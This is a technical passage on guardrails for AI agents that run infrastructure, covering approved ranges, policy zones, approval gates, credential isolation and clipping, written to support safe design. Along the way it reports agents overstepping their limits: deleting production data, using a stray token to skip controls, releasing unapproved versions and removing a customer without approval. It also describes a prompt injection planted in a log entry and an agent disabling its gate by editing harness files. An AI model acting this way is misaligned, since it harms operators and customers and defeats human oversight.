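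An easier way to set ranges is to take them from operating history. Lazic and colleagues used past data to set the safe range for each fan and valve in a data center, and suggest starting with a conservative range and widening it gradually where no such data exist. The real system has already run at the values in its history without failing. But past data don't show what happens at untried values, and older controllers often use only a small part of the possible range. In the same study, a model that learned from three hours of deliberate exploration controlled the data center floor at about 6.5% lower cost than one that learned from a week of ordinary operation, even though the week supplied 56 times as much data.

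Setting each parameter's range separately from past values can permit combinations that have never been used. The shop may have run 20 replicas in one month and 8 GB replicas in another, but never 20 replicas of 8 GB each. Ranges that extend to the highest past value of each parameter would permit the 160 GB request.

A simulation lets engineers try dangerous settings without consequences, and here "validated" means that the simulated system stayed within its limits. That result is only as reliable as the simulation's match to the real system, which takes work to establish. BCOOLER's team had no accurate simulator of the plant. Their learned model at first predicted the recorded data well, but its predictions did not depend on the controller's actions, because the old controller had rarely varied them. The model would have been useless for finding a safe limit, and its average error did not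 reveal the problem. The team found it by changing one setting at a time, such as a chiller's temperature by half a degree, and comparing the predicted effect with what experts and past data led them to expect.

Physical laws and equipment specifications give firmer numbers. *Toward Physics-Guided Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites a maximum of 32 °C for one common class of server and notes that many operators keep the room well below it. The manufacturer has done the testing, but the operator still has to show that the sensor measures the temperature the specification refers to.

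Some limits are set by judgement. In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026), a language-model agent writes recipes for a machine that coats mirrors with very thin layers. Project policy limits how fast the power may rise, how thick a coating may be and how long a run may last, but the machine has no built-in lock that enforces these limits. The safety software also has no model of the coating process, so a recipe could pass every check and still make a bad mirror. Limits set by judgement can be sensible, but the people who rely on them should know how they were set.

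All these sources share a weakness. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that run networks and computer systems, points out that even a sound check guarantees only the rules and conditions it models. Such a check doesn't protect against stale data, a fault in the checker or equipment that doesn't carry out a command correctly.

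### When the system changes

A range can become wrong without anyone editing it. Suppose the shop's limit of 20 replicas was set because the database accepts 200 connections and each replica opens 10. If a new version of checkout opens 15 per replica, the true limit drops to 13, but the rule set still permits 20. An agent that stays within its range can then cut customers off from the database. If the engineers had stored the limit as a formula, connections available divided by connections per replica, the gate could have recalculated it.

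Physical equipment changes more gradually. Chillers lose capacity over months and years as dirt and mineral deposits build up, then recover at once when someone cleans them. Sensors also drift. At one of BCOOLER's sites, the supply water had to stay at or below 45 °F, as measured on the shared supply pipe, but a chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor on that pipe. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47 °F to get 45 °F water at the pipe. A gate that capped the chiller setting at 45 °F would have blocked this acceptable setting. If the sensor had drifted the other way, the same gate would have allowed settings that made the water too warm. Recalibrating the sensor would change the correct limit again, in a single day.

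Engineers can guard against this by recording, next to each range, the software version, hardware and sensor calibration under which they tested it. When one of these changes, the gate can fall back to a narrower range until someone repeats the test. Alternatively, they can limit the outcome that matters and have the gate calculate whether each proposed action would keep the system within that limit.

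### The agentic radio zone

A radio dynamic zone is an area where researchers may run wireless experiments outside the usual spectrum rules if they protect incumbents, the existing users of those frequencies. Software in current zones follows rules written in advance, so when an experiment causes interference that its designers did not foresee, the only remaining response is to shut the experiment down. *Agentic RDZ* (Nguyen, Gemmi and colleagues, 2026), a project at Northeastern University, uses agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 to diagnose and fix problems, and puts a gate between the agents and the radio equipment.

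The incumbent in their test is a satellite earth station, and the limit follows from how much noise its receiver already has. Any receiver produces thermal noise with a power of N = kTB, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the receiver's noise temperature and B is the bandwidth. With T = 150 K and B = 36 MHz:

- N = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 150 × 36 × 10⁶ ≈ 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ watts.
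- In dBm, which are decibels relative to one milliwatt, this is about −101.3 dBm.
- A recommendation of the International Telecommunication Union keeps interference at least 10 dB below the noise, which means at most a tenth of it.
- The limit is therefore about 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ watts, or −111.3 dBm.

The formula is not disputed, but the temperature is an assumption about the station. For a quieter receiver at 100 K, the same formula gives a stricter limit of about −113.0 dBm.

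The agent controls interference indirectly, by reducing the transmitter's power, lowering its data-coding rate or switching off some of the 106 resource blocks, the narrow slices into which a 5G signal divides its bandwidth. The power reaching the satellite station depends on the combination of these settings and on the hardware, so the interference limit is a coupled constraint.

The gate calculates the interference that would result from each proposed action before admitting it. It starts from a current, calibrated measurement of the interference, I. If the agent proposes to switch off blocks, the gate subtracts their measured contribution from I. If the agent proposes to change the power by d decibels, the gate multiplies I by 10^(d/10). It admits the action only if the result is within the interference limit and the action stays within the transmitted-power caps, the experiment's permitted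 frequencies and the zone's geographic boundary. The agent may supply its own forecast, but the gate does not rely on it.

In the main trial, interference had reached 6.75 times the limit. Cutting power by 6 dB would have left it at about 1.7 times the limit, so the gate would have rejected that proposal. A 9 dB cut would have brought it to 0.85 times the limit, which is acceptable. Real transmitters do not always follow this scaling exactly, so the system measures again after each action.

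Language models are too slow to be the incumbent's only protection. A separate program, which Nguyen and colleagues call a reflex, therefore compares the estimated interference with the limit every 100 milliseconds. If the estimate exceeds the limit, the reflex immediately switches off a set of blocks chosen when the experiment was admitted to the zone. The reflex uses no language model and keeps working if the agents crash.

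To test the system, the researchers switched the experiment to full power and full bandwidth. Their equipment generates the signal at 3.58 GHz and converts it to 10 GHz by subtracting it from 13.58 GHz, which reverses the spectrum. Stray emissions therefore fell mainly in the band just below the signal, where the satellite station was receiving. An agent compared the measured spectrum with the declared settings and identified the reversal as the cause. Ordinary software then chose the least disruptive fix that met the limit, which was to switch off the blocks responsible. The gate checked the fix, a second agent applied it, and a new measurement confirmed the result.

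In the trial the paper describes in detail, interference fell from 6.75 times the limit to 0.496 times the limit, which moved the margin from −8.29 to +3.05 decibels. The agents detected and repaired the violation in all ten trials, and the experiment kept 76% of its achievable data rate, whereas a shutdown would have kept none. The median times for detection, decision, action and verification add up to 73.74 seconds for the whole loop. The reflex needed 0.14 milliseconds of computing. Its full response also includes sensing and sending the command. Nguyen and colleagues give a design budget of 200 milliseconds for that full response but do not report a measured total.

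The division of labour is convincing, because without the reflex the satellite station would have had more than a minute of excess interference while the agents worked. The agents' benefit is harder to judge, because shutdown is a weak baseline. The reflex also works by switching off blocks, so a conventional system with a prepared mask might have kept much of the experiment running too. Agents should be most useful when nobody anticipated the cause, but the researchers tested only one fault, which they had introduced themselves.

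Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%. All ten trials used one testbed with a single two-metre radio link. The testbed had no satellite station, so the researchers measured the signal with a spectrum analyser and calculated what a station's antenna and receiver would have picked up. They have not yet added sensors at the edge of the zone.

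## Dividing actions into zones and controlling deployment

Approved ranges limit the numbers an agent can set, but many harmful actions don't involve setting a number. The agents at PocketOS and Replit deleted data, and the shop's agent tried to release a version that nobody had approved. Policy zones cover actions like these by sorting them into those the agent may take freely, those that need approval, and those that are forbidden.

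### Drawing the zones

Four attributes place an action in a zone: who acts, which action, on which object, and in which environment. Written as a function, the zones give one rule to each combination:

z(who, action, object, environment) ∈ {free, approval, never}

Suppose the online shop's agent can now also propose changes to the shop's infrastructure, meaning its servers, networks and databases. The company might draw the agent's zones like this:

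| Action | Object | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs and measurements | Any service | Free | Free |
| Scale within the approved range | Checkout, search | Free | Free |
| Release a new version that passed its tests | Shop software | Free | Approval |
| Return to the previous version | Shop software | Free | Free |
| Propose an infrastructure change | Any | Free | Free |
| Put an infrastructure change into effect | Any | Free | Approval |
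| Delete a database or its backups | Any database | Approval | Never |
| Change the rule set or the agent's own permissions | The gate | Never | Never |

Any combination missing from the table counts as "never". If two rows fit the same action, the stricter rule applies, so the agent cannot make an infrastructure change that would also delete a production database. An engineer who wants to delete one has to do it by hand.

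Leaving out an attribute makes the rules cruder. If the company ignored the environment, it would have to require approval for both staging and production releases or for neither. If it ignored the object, the same rule would apply to restarting a web server and restarting the main database.

The gate should determine the environment from the system a call will reach, not from the agent's own classification. The PocketOS agent apparently misidentified a production volume as a staging one. Objects can also be misclassified. A company with 300 services will probably group them by labels such as "holds customer data" instead of writing a row for each. A database with the wrong label then falls into the wrong zone, and an agent that can edit labels can move objects between zones.

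Rules on who may take an action have to cover the person behind a request as well as the agent. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies, describes an agent that installs security patches and can write to most files on a company's devices. An insider without administrator rights asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow it to.

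*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes that a request carry only the rights that both the agent and the person it works for have. If a support clerk can't release software, neither can an agent working for that clerk. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) applies the same rule to agents that call other agents, so that an agent can't gain rights by passing its work to one that has more.

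Podala Narasimha's own zones are for Kubernetes, a widely used system that runs programs across a cluster of machines. They sort tools into four tiers, for reading, proposing changes, making direct changes, and deleting. Agents may read and propose changes in every environment. They may make direct changes freely in development, but people are notified of changes in staging and must approve them in production. Deletions need approval in development and staging and are forbidden in production. Agents can propose changes everywhere because a person still has to accept them, which makes proposing a useful alternative to acting.

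### Reversibility and blast radius

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) sorts actions by five criteria and treats reversibility as the most important, because "reversibility converts an error into a cost." If the shop's agent runs 12 replicas of checkout when 8 would do, the company pays for four extra replicas until someone scales checkout back down. But if the agent deletes the order history, the company may never be able to recover it.

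Small actions can be irreversible too. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved the removal, and the assistant could not undo it. A rule based on blast radius alone would have allowed the removal because its blast radius was tiny.

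Bilal and colleagues divide the actions an agent can take during an incident into two classes. Low-risk actions have well-tested ways of undoing them. High-risk actions have lasting side effects or change something the system relies on to work correctly. Examples include schema migrations, which change the structure of a database, broad policy changes, and permanent configuration edits. They argue that each organisation must write this division into its policy rather than leave it to the prompt.

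Actions that look alike can belong in different classes. Switching traffic to a spare web server is usually low-risk if the server stores no data itself, but switching to another copy of a database can disrupt the order in which the database records changes or show customers inconsistent data.

A method for undoing an action needs to be tested because it may not work. The shop can safely return from version 2.4.1 to 2.4.0 only if 2.4.0 can read everything that 2.4.1 wrote. Backups make a database deletion only partly reversible. If the shop takes 20 orders a minute and the agent deletes the database at noon, restoring the last backup, from midnight, loses 14,400 orders. Engineers should therefore try each rollback under realistic load, time it, and record what it doesn't restore.

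In one of Ghanem's examples, the zone depends on whether the company has tested automatic restoration. If it has, an automated system may cut a production machine off from the network without approval. Otherwise, a person has to approve each case. Ghanem's other four criteria are how bad an error would be, how quickly someone must act, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence the information used to make the decision. The framework is a reasoned proposal without experimental support, and it leaves each organisation to decide what counts as "high" or "low".

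Bilal and colleagues suggest a score for the risk of a change Δ:

Risk(Δ) = α · Blast(Δ) + β · Novelty(Δ) + γ · (1 − Coverage(Δ))

Blast estimates how much the change could affect, Novelty measures how far it departs from changes known to be safe, and Coverage measures how thoroughly tests exercise what the change touches. The gate would let a change run only if it passes the policy checks and its score is below a limit. Bilal and colleagues recommend giving the agent less autonomy when coverage is low.

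A sum like this can hide a serious risk. Suppose each part ranges from 0 to 1, all three weights are one third, and the limit is 0.5. A change that affects the whole shop but is routine and fully tested scores only 0.33, so it runs without human review. Routine changes sometimes fail, so blast radius needs its own cap. Bilal and colleagues list such a cap among the conditions a gate could check.

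### Authorising fast actions in advance

Some actions can't wait for approval. If a new version starts rejecting payments at three in the morning, the engineer on duty may need ten minutes to wake up, log in and understand the problem. Requiring approval for a rollback would prolong the failure.

Ghanem proposes that an accountable person define in advance a class of actions that the machine may take at speed, set bounds on it, and review what happened afterwards. Every action in the class must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. For example, a security system may block a suspicious network address if the block expires automatically. Actions outside the class wait for approval, and the machine may not take any that can't wait.

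The shop could authorise three fast actions: adding replicas within the approved range, returning to the previous version, and withdrawing a new version from customers. Each leaves the shop in a known state that it was running in recently. Deleting old data to free space on a full disk can be just as urgent, but it doesn't belong among these actions. Instead, the company could keep spare disk space that the agent is allowed to add.

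Ghanem's detailed table is looser than this principle. It permits fast autonomous action when the action is reversible *or* when a strong independent check exists, so an irreversible action could qualify if it passes such a check. Requiring reversibility in every case is safer, because even a good check can miss an important problem.

Reversible actions also need a limit on repetition. Podala Narasimha describes an agent that keeps restarting a program whose failures come from a database it depends on. Each restart is harmless, but together they make the incident worse. The proposed remedy is a limit on changes to each object, plus a circuit breaker that stops the agent and calls a person. The breaker trips after repeated failed repairs or repeated refusals, or when a change doesn't improve the measurement that prompted it.

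### From proposal to live use

A production release needs more than one check, because an agent might reach production by several routes. The shop could send every change that needs approval through these steps:

| Step | What happens | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The agent submits an edit to the shop's configuration files | A change with no record |
| Computed plan | Software lists everything the edit would create, alter or delete | A small edit with large hidden effects |
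| Plan check | Software compares the plan with the rule set | A change in a "never" zone or outside an approved range |
| Approval | A person approves one exact plan | A release without approval, or under an approval for something else |
| Deployment identity | A separate program carries out the plan with its own credentials | A release made directly by the agent |
| Admission control | The cluster checks each request before accepting it | A forbidden change made with stolen or misused credentials |
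| Canary release | A small share of customers gets the new version | A full release when people approved only a trial |
| Rollback | Software restores the previous version | The continued use of a release that failed or lacked approval |

Terraform, the most widely used tool for planning infrastructure changes, works from files that describe the infrastructure a company wants. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) explains its workflow. Terraform keeps a state file that records the resources it manages and their current settings. The command `terraform plan` works out which actions would make the real infrastructure match the description, and `terraform apply` carries them out.

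The plan check should apply the same approved ranges that the gate applies to direct calls. Otherwise an agent that can't call `scale(checkout, production, 120)` could get the same result by writing 120 in a configuration file.

**Approving one exact plan.** Podala Narasimha ties each approval to a hash of the action and its arguments, and lets it expire. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from some data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different one. For a plan p, the rule is to proceed only if

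H(p) = h and t < t_end

where h is the hash the person approved, t is the current time and t_end is when the approval expires. An agent therefore can't get approval for a harmless plan and then substitute another.

For this to work, the plan should identify the software by the software's own hash. If it names only "version 2.4.1", someone could attach that label to different software after the approval without changing the plan's hash. Terraform also will not run a saved plan if its state file has changed since it made the plan, but it may not detect a change someone made directly in the cloud.

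The person approving a change needs more than the agent's explanation. Bilal and colleagues suggest a bundle with the exact change, the conditions it depends on, the results of completed checks, the plan for gradual release, the triggers for rollback, and links to the evidence. For the shop's release, the bundle would show whether anyone had tested 2.4.0 on data written by 2.4.1.

Deployment needs an identity separate from the agent's, because an agent that holds production credentials can skip all the earlier steps, as the PocketOS agent did with a token it found. In Podala Narasimha's design, the agent has no network connection to the cluster's control interface. Tool servers behind the gate hold the credentials, and a separate program applies the configuration changes that people have accepted. The files that control this program need protection too, because an agent that can edit them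 can use the program's permissions.

The cluster can check an agent's requests again after the gate does. Kubernetes' ordinary permissions can let an account scale a program, but they can't block only scaling to zero. An admission policy can, because it checks the contents of each request before the cluster accepts it. Podala Narasimha's example policy stops agents from deleting programs, scaling them to zero, or changing the parts of the cluster that control it. The policy still applies if someone steals a token and bypasses the gate.

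This example applies only to accounts in the agents' own section of the cluster. Most changes in Podala Narasimha's design come from tool servers or the deployment program, which have different accounts, so an operator who copied the example would leave those changes outside the policy. The description of the full design does extend the policy to the tool servers. The example also covers running programs but not storage volumes, so protecting data would take another rule or tighter permissions.

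Podala Narasimha describes an attack in which a log entry contains an instruction for an agent to scale checkout to zero. The attack would have to get past the agent's separation of untrusted text from instructions, then the gate, then the admission policy. This is a good reason to repeat important rules in two places, but the paper reports no measured results. Repetition also helps less if the same person makes the same mistake in both places.

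A canary release limits the damage from a bad version by sending it only a small share of traffic at first, but it doesn't check whether someone had the authority to release that version. Suppose checkout handles 2,000 requests a minute and the new version gets 5% of them, or 1,000 requests in ten minutes. If the old version fails on 0.1% of requests and the new one on 1%, the canary should produce about ten errors instead of one.

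A rule that rolls back after five errors would catch the faulty version about 97% of the time. It would wrongly reject a version as good as the old one about 0.4% of the time, assuming errors occur independently. It would miss a version that charges customers the wrong amount without reporting an error, so the company should also compare order totals and payments.

During a gradual release, two versions run side by side. Bilal and colleagues point out that safety rules must hold at every intermediate step, not only at the end. If version 2.4.1 renames a database column, the 95% of customers still on 2.4.0 could become unable to pay as soon as the canary starts.

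### A rename that would destroy a database

Suppose someone asks the shop's agent to make the names in the infrastructure files clearer. The files list the production database as `main`. The agent changes this name to `orders`, and the edit looks harmless because it changes only one word.

Terraform uses these names to match the descriptions in the files to real resources. Its state file lists a database called `main`, which no longer appears in the files, and the files now describe a database called `orders`, which isn't in the state file. Terraform therefore plans to delete `main` and create `orders`, which would be empty.

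The gate might miss the deletion if it checked only the agent's edit, since agents may propose infrastructure changes without restriction. The computed plan shows the deletion, and the plan check rejects it because no agent may delete a production database. This rule has to cover every database deletion, because a check that searched only for replacements would let this plan through. Terraform marks a resource as a replacement when it deletes and recreates it under the same name, but here it lists a deletion and a creation under two different names.

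Terraform's own protection can also fail here. Engineers can add a `prevent_destroy` setting to a resource's description, but Terraform stops applying it once the rename removes the description under the old name. A deletion lock at the cloud provider is more reliable, as long as the deployment program can't switch it off.

Later steps in the path would help little. If the database is a separate cloud service, the Kubernetes cluster never receives the deletion request, so it can't reject it. A canary release divides customers between versions of a program, but all the versions use the same database. Reversing the edit would restore the old name but not the orders.

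The correct fix is for the agent to add a `moved` entry to the files, so that Terraform treats `main` and `orders` as the same database. The new plan doesn't delete or create anything, and a person can approve it. Because the plan has changed, any earlier approval no longer applies.

A Terraform plan that shows no problems can still be incomplete because, as Yang and colleagues note, it covers only the resources Terraform manages. If an engineer once created a copy of the database by hand for monthly reports, the plan doesn't show how the change would affect that copy.

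Terraform can also undo good changes that people made outside it. Engineers often fix an incident directly because editing the files takes longer, and the next Terraform run may then restore the old setting. Likewise, if the files set checkout to 8 replicas and the shop's agent scales it to 12 during a sale, a Terraform run for an unrelated infrastructure change could return it to 8. The company can avoid this by configuring Terraform to leave the replica count to the agent.

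Yang and colleagues built an agent, NSync, that reads the cloud's activity logs and updates the files to match changes made directly in the cloud. In 372 test scenarios across five real projects, its first attempt was right 80% of the time on average, compared with 49% for an off-the-shelf agent running on Claude. With three attempts, at least one was right in 97% of cases. NSync would save engineers a lot of work, but it is wrong often enough that its edits need the same plan check and approval as any others.

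### What official guidance asks for

Government guidance is more cautious than most of these designs. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers computers that control physical equipment, such as power stations and water plants. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with eight partners, and together they represent seven countries. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of such equipment when no person is in the loop, and say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

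The agencies also want AI-controlled processes to be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual control. They recommend testing on separate equipment first where possible, and sending data out of the control network to the AI without giving it lasting access. This creates a zone where the AI can observe but has no route to act. The agencies warn that workers who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need to take over, so operators that count on manual fallback should have staff practise it.

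Operators can follow this advice and still authorise fast actions in advance. One of CISA's reasons for keeping a person involved is that AI may respond too slowly for industrial equipment. A conventional controller can handle urgent actions, as the reflex did in the radio experiment, while the language model proposes slower changes for a person to approve.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. It also suggests asking whether a repetitive task needs doing at all, since dropping it may be safer than automating it.

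According to TechInformed, the agencies also want human approval for high-impact or hard-to-reverse actions, such as resetting systems or deleting critical records. Requests to delete logs should wait for human review. A strict reading of the advice to stick to low-risk tasks would keep the shop's agent away from production releases. The advice on approvals suggests a more practical reading, in which the agent may prepare a release but a person decides whether it happens.

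Permissions can also become outdated. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that if software checks permissions only when an agent starts, an attacker can exploit an old "allow" decision. In their example, a company reviews a purchasing agent's permissions only at launch. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments under the agent's name, and the logs look normal. The gate therefore has to check the zone at every call, and the company has to review the zones periodically. In separate advice in July, ASD (2026) recommended having a way to interrupt or halt agents when necessary.

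The World Economic Forum's playbook, written with the consulting firm Capgemini, gives the most detail on how to record permissions. It distinguishes what an agent can do from what an organisation has authorised it to do in a particular job. The shop's agent may be able to scale the search service to zero, but that does not mean it is authorised to do so. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) similarly distinguishes preparing an action from putting it into effect. For example, an agent may draw up a $75,000 payment, but the instruction must not go out until the required people have approved it.

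The Forum proposes a written profile for each deployment. The profile sorts actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited, which correspond to the three zone rules. For each action with serious consequences, it records why the action matters, whether anyone can reverse it, what check it must pass, who approves it and whom to call if something goes wrong. An agent needs a separate profile for each job, and a release agent that works well in staging doesn't automatically gain authority in production. Moving an agent to a wider zone requires separate evidence and approval.

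A written profile can't stop an agent, so the Forum requires a technical control for every limit and says that no critical limit should depend only on another AI. Narrowing what the agent is able to do also helps, as the overly broad token in the PocketOS case showed.

Zones are harder to define when agents from different organisations deal with each other. The Forum notes that Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI sets different expectations for different deployment settings, particularly where no single party controls identity, authorisation and oversight. If the shop's agent orders stock from a supplier's agent, the shop can limit what its own agent offers but can't see or change the limits on the supplier's agent. The two companies may have different spending limits or approval rules, and the Forum's playbook offers no general way to resolve a conflict between them.

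## Checking each action before it runs

The gate checks each call against the approved ranges and policy zones. Its design determines whether an agent can get around a limit and what happens when a call would break one.

### The gate step by step

The gate handles each proposed action roughly as follows:

1. It intercepts the call. The harness passes the tool's name and arguments to the gate instead of running the tool.
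2. It resolves the arguments to real objects, looking up which service, file, database or software build each name refers to.
3. It collects evidence from the live system, such as the current number of replicas or the list of approvals.
4. It evaluates the rule set, with prohibitions before permissions. If no rule permits the action, the answer is no.
5. It chooses an outcome: run the action, ask a person, refuse, or run something safer instead.
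6. If the outcome is to run, it attaches the credentials and makes the call.
7. It logs the proposal, the evidence, the rule that settled the matter and the result. It logs refusals too, because a run of them may mean that a range is out of date.

Step 2 is necessary because a name doesn't always show which file or build the tool will use. The path `staging/../production/settings` begins with "staging", but the two dots mean "go up one folder", so it leads to a production file. A label such as "latest" can point to one build when the gate checks it and another when the tool runs. The gate should therefore give the tool the exact file or build it checked, not the name the agent wrote.

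Bilal and colleagues write the decision as a function:

g(a, E, Π, I) ∈ {allow, deny}

Here a is the proposed action and Π is the policy. E is the evidence, meaning the tool calls made so far and what they returned. I is the set of invariants, which are conditions that must always hold, such as checkout having at least four replicas. The function allows an action only if the policy permits it, the evidence supports it and the invariants still hold afterwards. The online shop needs a third answer, "ask", because some of its zones require approval. Its two tools then give these verdicts:

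| Proposed action | Evidence | Policy | Invariants | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `scale(checkout, production, 120)` | 8 replicas running, 4 GB each | Free within the approved range | Broken: 120 is above 20, and 480 GB exceeds the 96 GB pool | Refuse |
| `scale(checkout, production, 12)` | 8 replicas running, 4 GB each | Free within the approved range | Hold: 12 is in range and 48 GB fits | Run |
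| `deploy(2.4.1, production)` | Tests passed, no approval | Needs approval | Hold | Ask |
| `deploy(2.4.1, production)`, later | Tests passed, a person approved this exact build | Needs approval, and has it | Hold | Run |

The gate evaluates the release again after the approval, because the system may have changed while the request was waiting.

Evidence from tools needs careful handling because it may include text written by an attacker or a careless colleague. Bilal and colleagues sort sources into authoritative ones, such as verified configuration records, consultative ones, such as manuals and tickets, and untrusted ones, such as chat logs. If the agent reads "2.4.1 is approved" in a ticket, the gate shouldn't count that as an approval. It should check the system where approvers record their decisions.

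Bilal and colleagues also give pseudocode for the whole cycle, as an untested design. They leave the implementer to handle simultaneous calls and retries, either of which can make a correct rule fail. Suppose the shop's services are using 80 GB of the 96 GB pool, and two agents each propose a change that adds 12 GB. If the gate checks both at once, each check calculates a total of 92 GB and passes, but the two changes together would bring usage to 104 GB. The gate has to finish one change to the pool before it checks the next.

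Retrying `scale` is harmless because it sets the total number of replicas, so setting checkout to 12 twice still gives 12. A tool that *adds* four replicas would add eight if the harness resent the call after a lost connection.

An agent may also keep proposing the same forbidden action. In the pseudocode, every tool call uses up part of a budget, and the job goes to a person when the budget runs out. Bilal and colleagues point out that the cycle might never end if the agent can produce empty or repeated plans that use none of the budget.

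### Keeping credentials away from the agent

The gate can enforce the rules only if the agent has no other way to make the change, such as the stray token that the PocketOS agent used.

For this reason the gate, or a tool server behind it, should hold the credentials and use them only in step 6. The agent's workspace shouldn't contain tokens in files or settings, and its network should connect to the systems it changes only through the gate. Many cloud servers grant permissions to every program that runs on them, so an agent on such a server can have access to production even if its workspace contains no token.

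Credentials that work for one service and expire within minutes reduce the damage if one leaks, for example in a tool's error message.

An operator can test the gate by having an engineer log in with exactly the agent's access and try to set checkout to 21 replicas by every available route. If any route works, the gate fails Anderson's requirement that the check always be invoked.

### Where to put the check

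Software can check an action at several points between the model and the system it changes:

| Place | What it can check | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Generation of the tool call | Types, structure, fixed lists of values | Rules that depend on the live system |
| A wrapper around one tool | Every argument of that tool | Calls through other tools |
| A gateway between the agent and its tools | All calls sent through it, including limits that span several tools | Tools built into the harness |
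| The target system's own interface | Every request, from any sender | Limits that depend on the agent's job, unless the request identifies it |
| The operating system | Files, programs and network connections | A wrong value in a permitted message |

The earliest place to check an action is the model's output. A language model writes by picking one token, a short piece of text, at a time from a list of candidates. Constrained generation removes the candidates that would break a required format. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes this method for Claude and guarantees that the model's arguments match the tool's schema, the machine-readable description of what the tool accepts. An operator might therefore assume that a schema with a minimum of 4 and a maximum of 20 prevents the model from producing 120.

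That assumption is wrong for Claude. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, most of its helper libraries remove `minimum` and `maximum` from the schema and add them to the field's written description instead. Some then check the reply against the original schema. Without that check, the limit is only text in the prompt. Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* also says the feature doesn't support numerical constraints, and AWS says the same of structured outputs on Amazon Bedrock. Other providers may enforce bounds, so operators need to check the documentation for the model and service they use.

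AWS supports lists of permitted numbers, so an operator could enforce the range by listing every whole number from 4 to 20. But this can hide a mistake. If a model that writes numbers one digit at a time would otherwise write 120, the format forces it to stop at 12, which happens to be the right number for the shop. In the same way, 150 would become 15, and the log would show an ordinary request for 15 replicas.

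In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) built a gate that works in two of the other places. In library mode, developers add it to the agent's own program. In proxy mode, the user redirects the agent's traffic through a separate server without changing the agent's code. Only the library can check tools built into the agent's program, such as a command line. But the library runs inside the harness, so an agent that can edit the harness's files might be able to switch it off.

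The target system's own interface is the best place to enforce rules that must hold for everybody, such as the Kubernetes admission policy that forbids scaling to zero, because every action must pass through it. The operating system is mainly useful for closing routes around the gate, for instance by blocking network connections that don't go to it. The shop could sensibly use its gateway for ranges and zones, repeat the few "never" rules at the target, and use the schema only to catch wrong types early.

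### What to do with an action outside the limits

The simplest response is to refuse the call and give a reason. By default, Progent returns a message that explains why it blocked the call and asks the agent to try other tools or arguments. For the shop, the message might be "Checkout in production may have 4 to 20 replicas, and 8 are running", so the agent can correct 120 to 12. If the gate has refused a forbidden deletion, the message should make clear that no variation of the request will pass. Progent's rules can also stop the agent altogether or let the user decide what to do next.

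A checker should limit how many times a model can retry a rejected action. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes a checker for conversational agents, used in autism therapy at home and to calm pupils in schools. If a reply breaks a rule, the checker sends the model a description of the error, and the model generates another reply. After a set number of failed attempts, the system can use a prepared fallback.

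Asking a person to approve an action works well when the action may be right but needs judgement, such as a release, but less well when a number is out of range. An engineer on duty who approves 24 replicas is overriding a limit of 20 that was set by a test, and may not know why the limit exists.

The gate can also run a different action from the one the agent proposed. It might keep the current 8 replicas, or it might move the value to the nearest one allowed:

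a′ = argmin ‖a − a_proposed‖, over all a in A_ok(s)

This formula gives the permitted action a′ closest to the proposed one. When the action is a single number, engineers call this clipping. For example, with an upper limit of 20, a proposed value of 120 becomes 20.

Clipping is risky when the agent's request was a mistake, because the gate then turns an obviously wrong request into a plausible one and runs it:

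- The agent meant 12 replicas and wrote 120. Clipping gives 20, which is eight too many and, at 4 GB each, takes up 80 GB of the 96 GB pool.
- The agent meant to shut down a test service and named production checkout by mistake, with 0 replicas. Clipping gives 4. If 12 were running at a busy hour, checkout has just lost two thirds of its capacity.
- The agent meant 4 GB of memory but gave the figure in megabytes, as 4,096. Clipping gives 8 GB, twice what it wanted.

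A refusal would have exposed all three errors. If the gate silently clips the value, the tool reports success, the agent continues as though it had 120 replicas, and nobody learns that the agent confuses units.

Clipping also requires a measure of distance, and the choice of units can change the result. Suppose one tool sets both replicas and memory, and the agent proposes 20 replicas with 8 GB each, which exceeds the pool. If the gate measures memory in gigabytes, the nearest allowed combination is 19 replicas with 5 GB each. If it measures memory in megabytes, every change to memory counts a thousand times as much, and the nearest combination is 12 replicas with 8 GB each. Services and software versions have no sensible measure of distance, since `search` is not an approximation of `checkout`.

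Clipping worked well for the random exploration on Google's server floor because a random value has no intention behind it. For a language-model agent, a reasonable compromise is to clip only small overshoots, tell the agent about every correction, and log it. Ramnauth and colleagues similarly respond to slight violations with feedback and to large ones with rejection. The shop's gate could change 21 to 20 and report the change, but refuse 120.

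### Shields for trained controllers

Replacing unsafe actions is a technique developed largely for reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) proposed a component called a shield that keeps the controller safe during and after learning.

Engineers first write the safety requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time. For example, a valve might have to stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. They also supply a simplified model of how the surroundings can respond. Software then treats the problem as a game in which the surroundings move, the controller responds, and the controller loses if it ever enters an unsafe state. The software computes in advance all the states from which the controller can always avoid losing.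 The shield permits only actions that keep the controller in those states.

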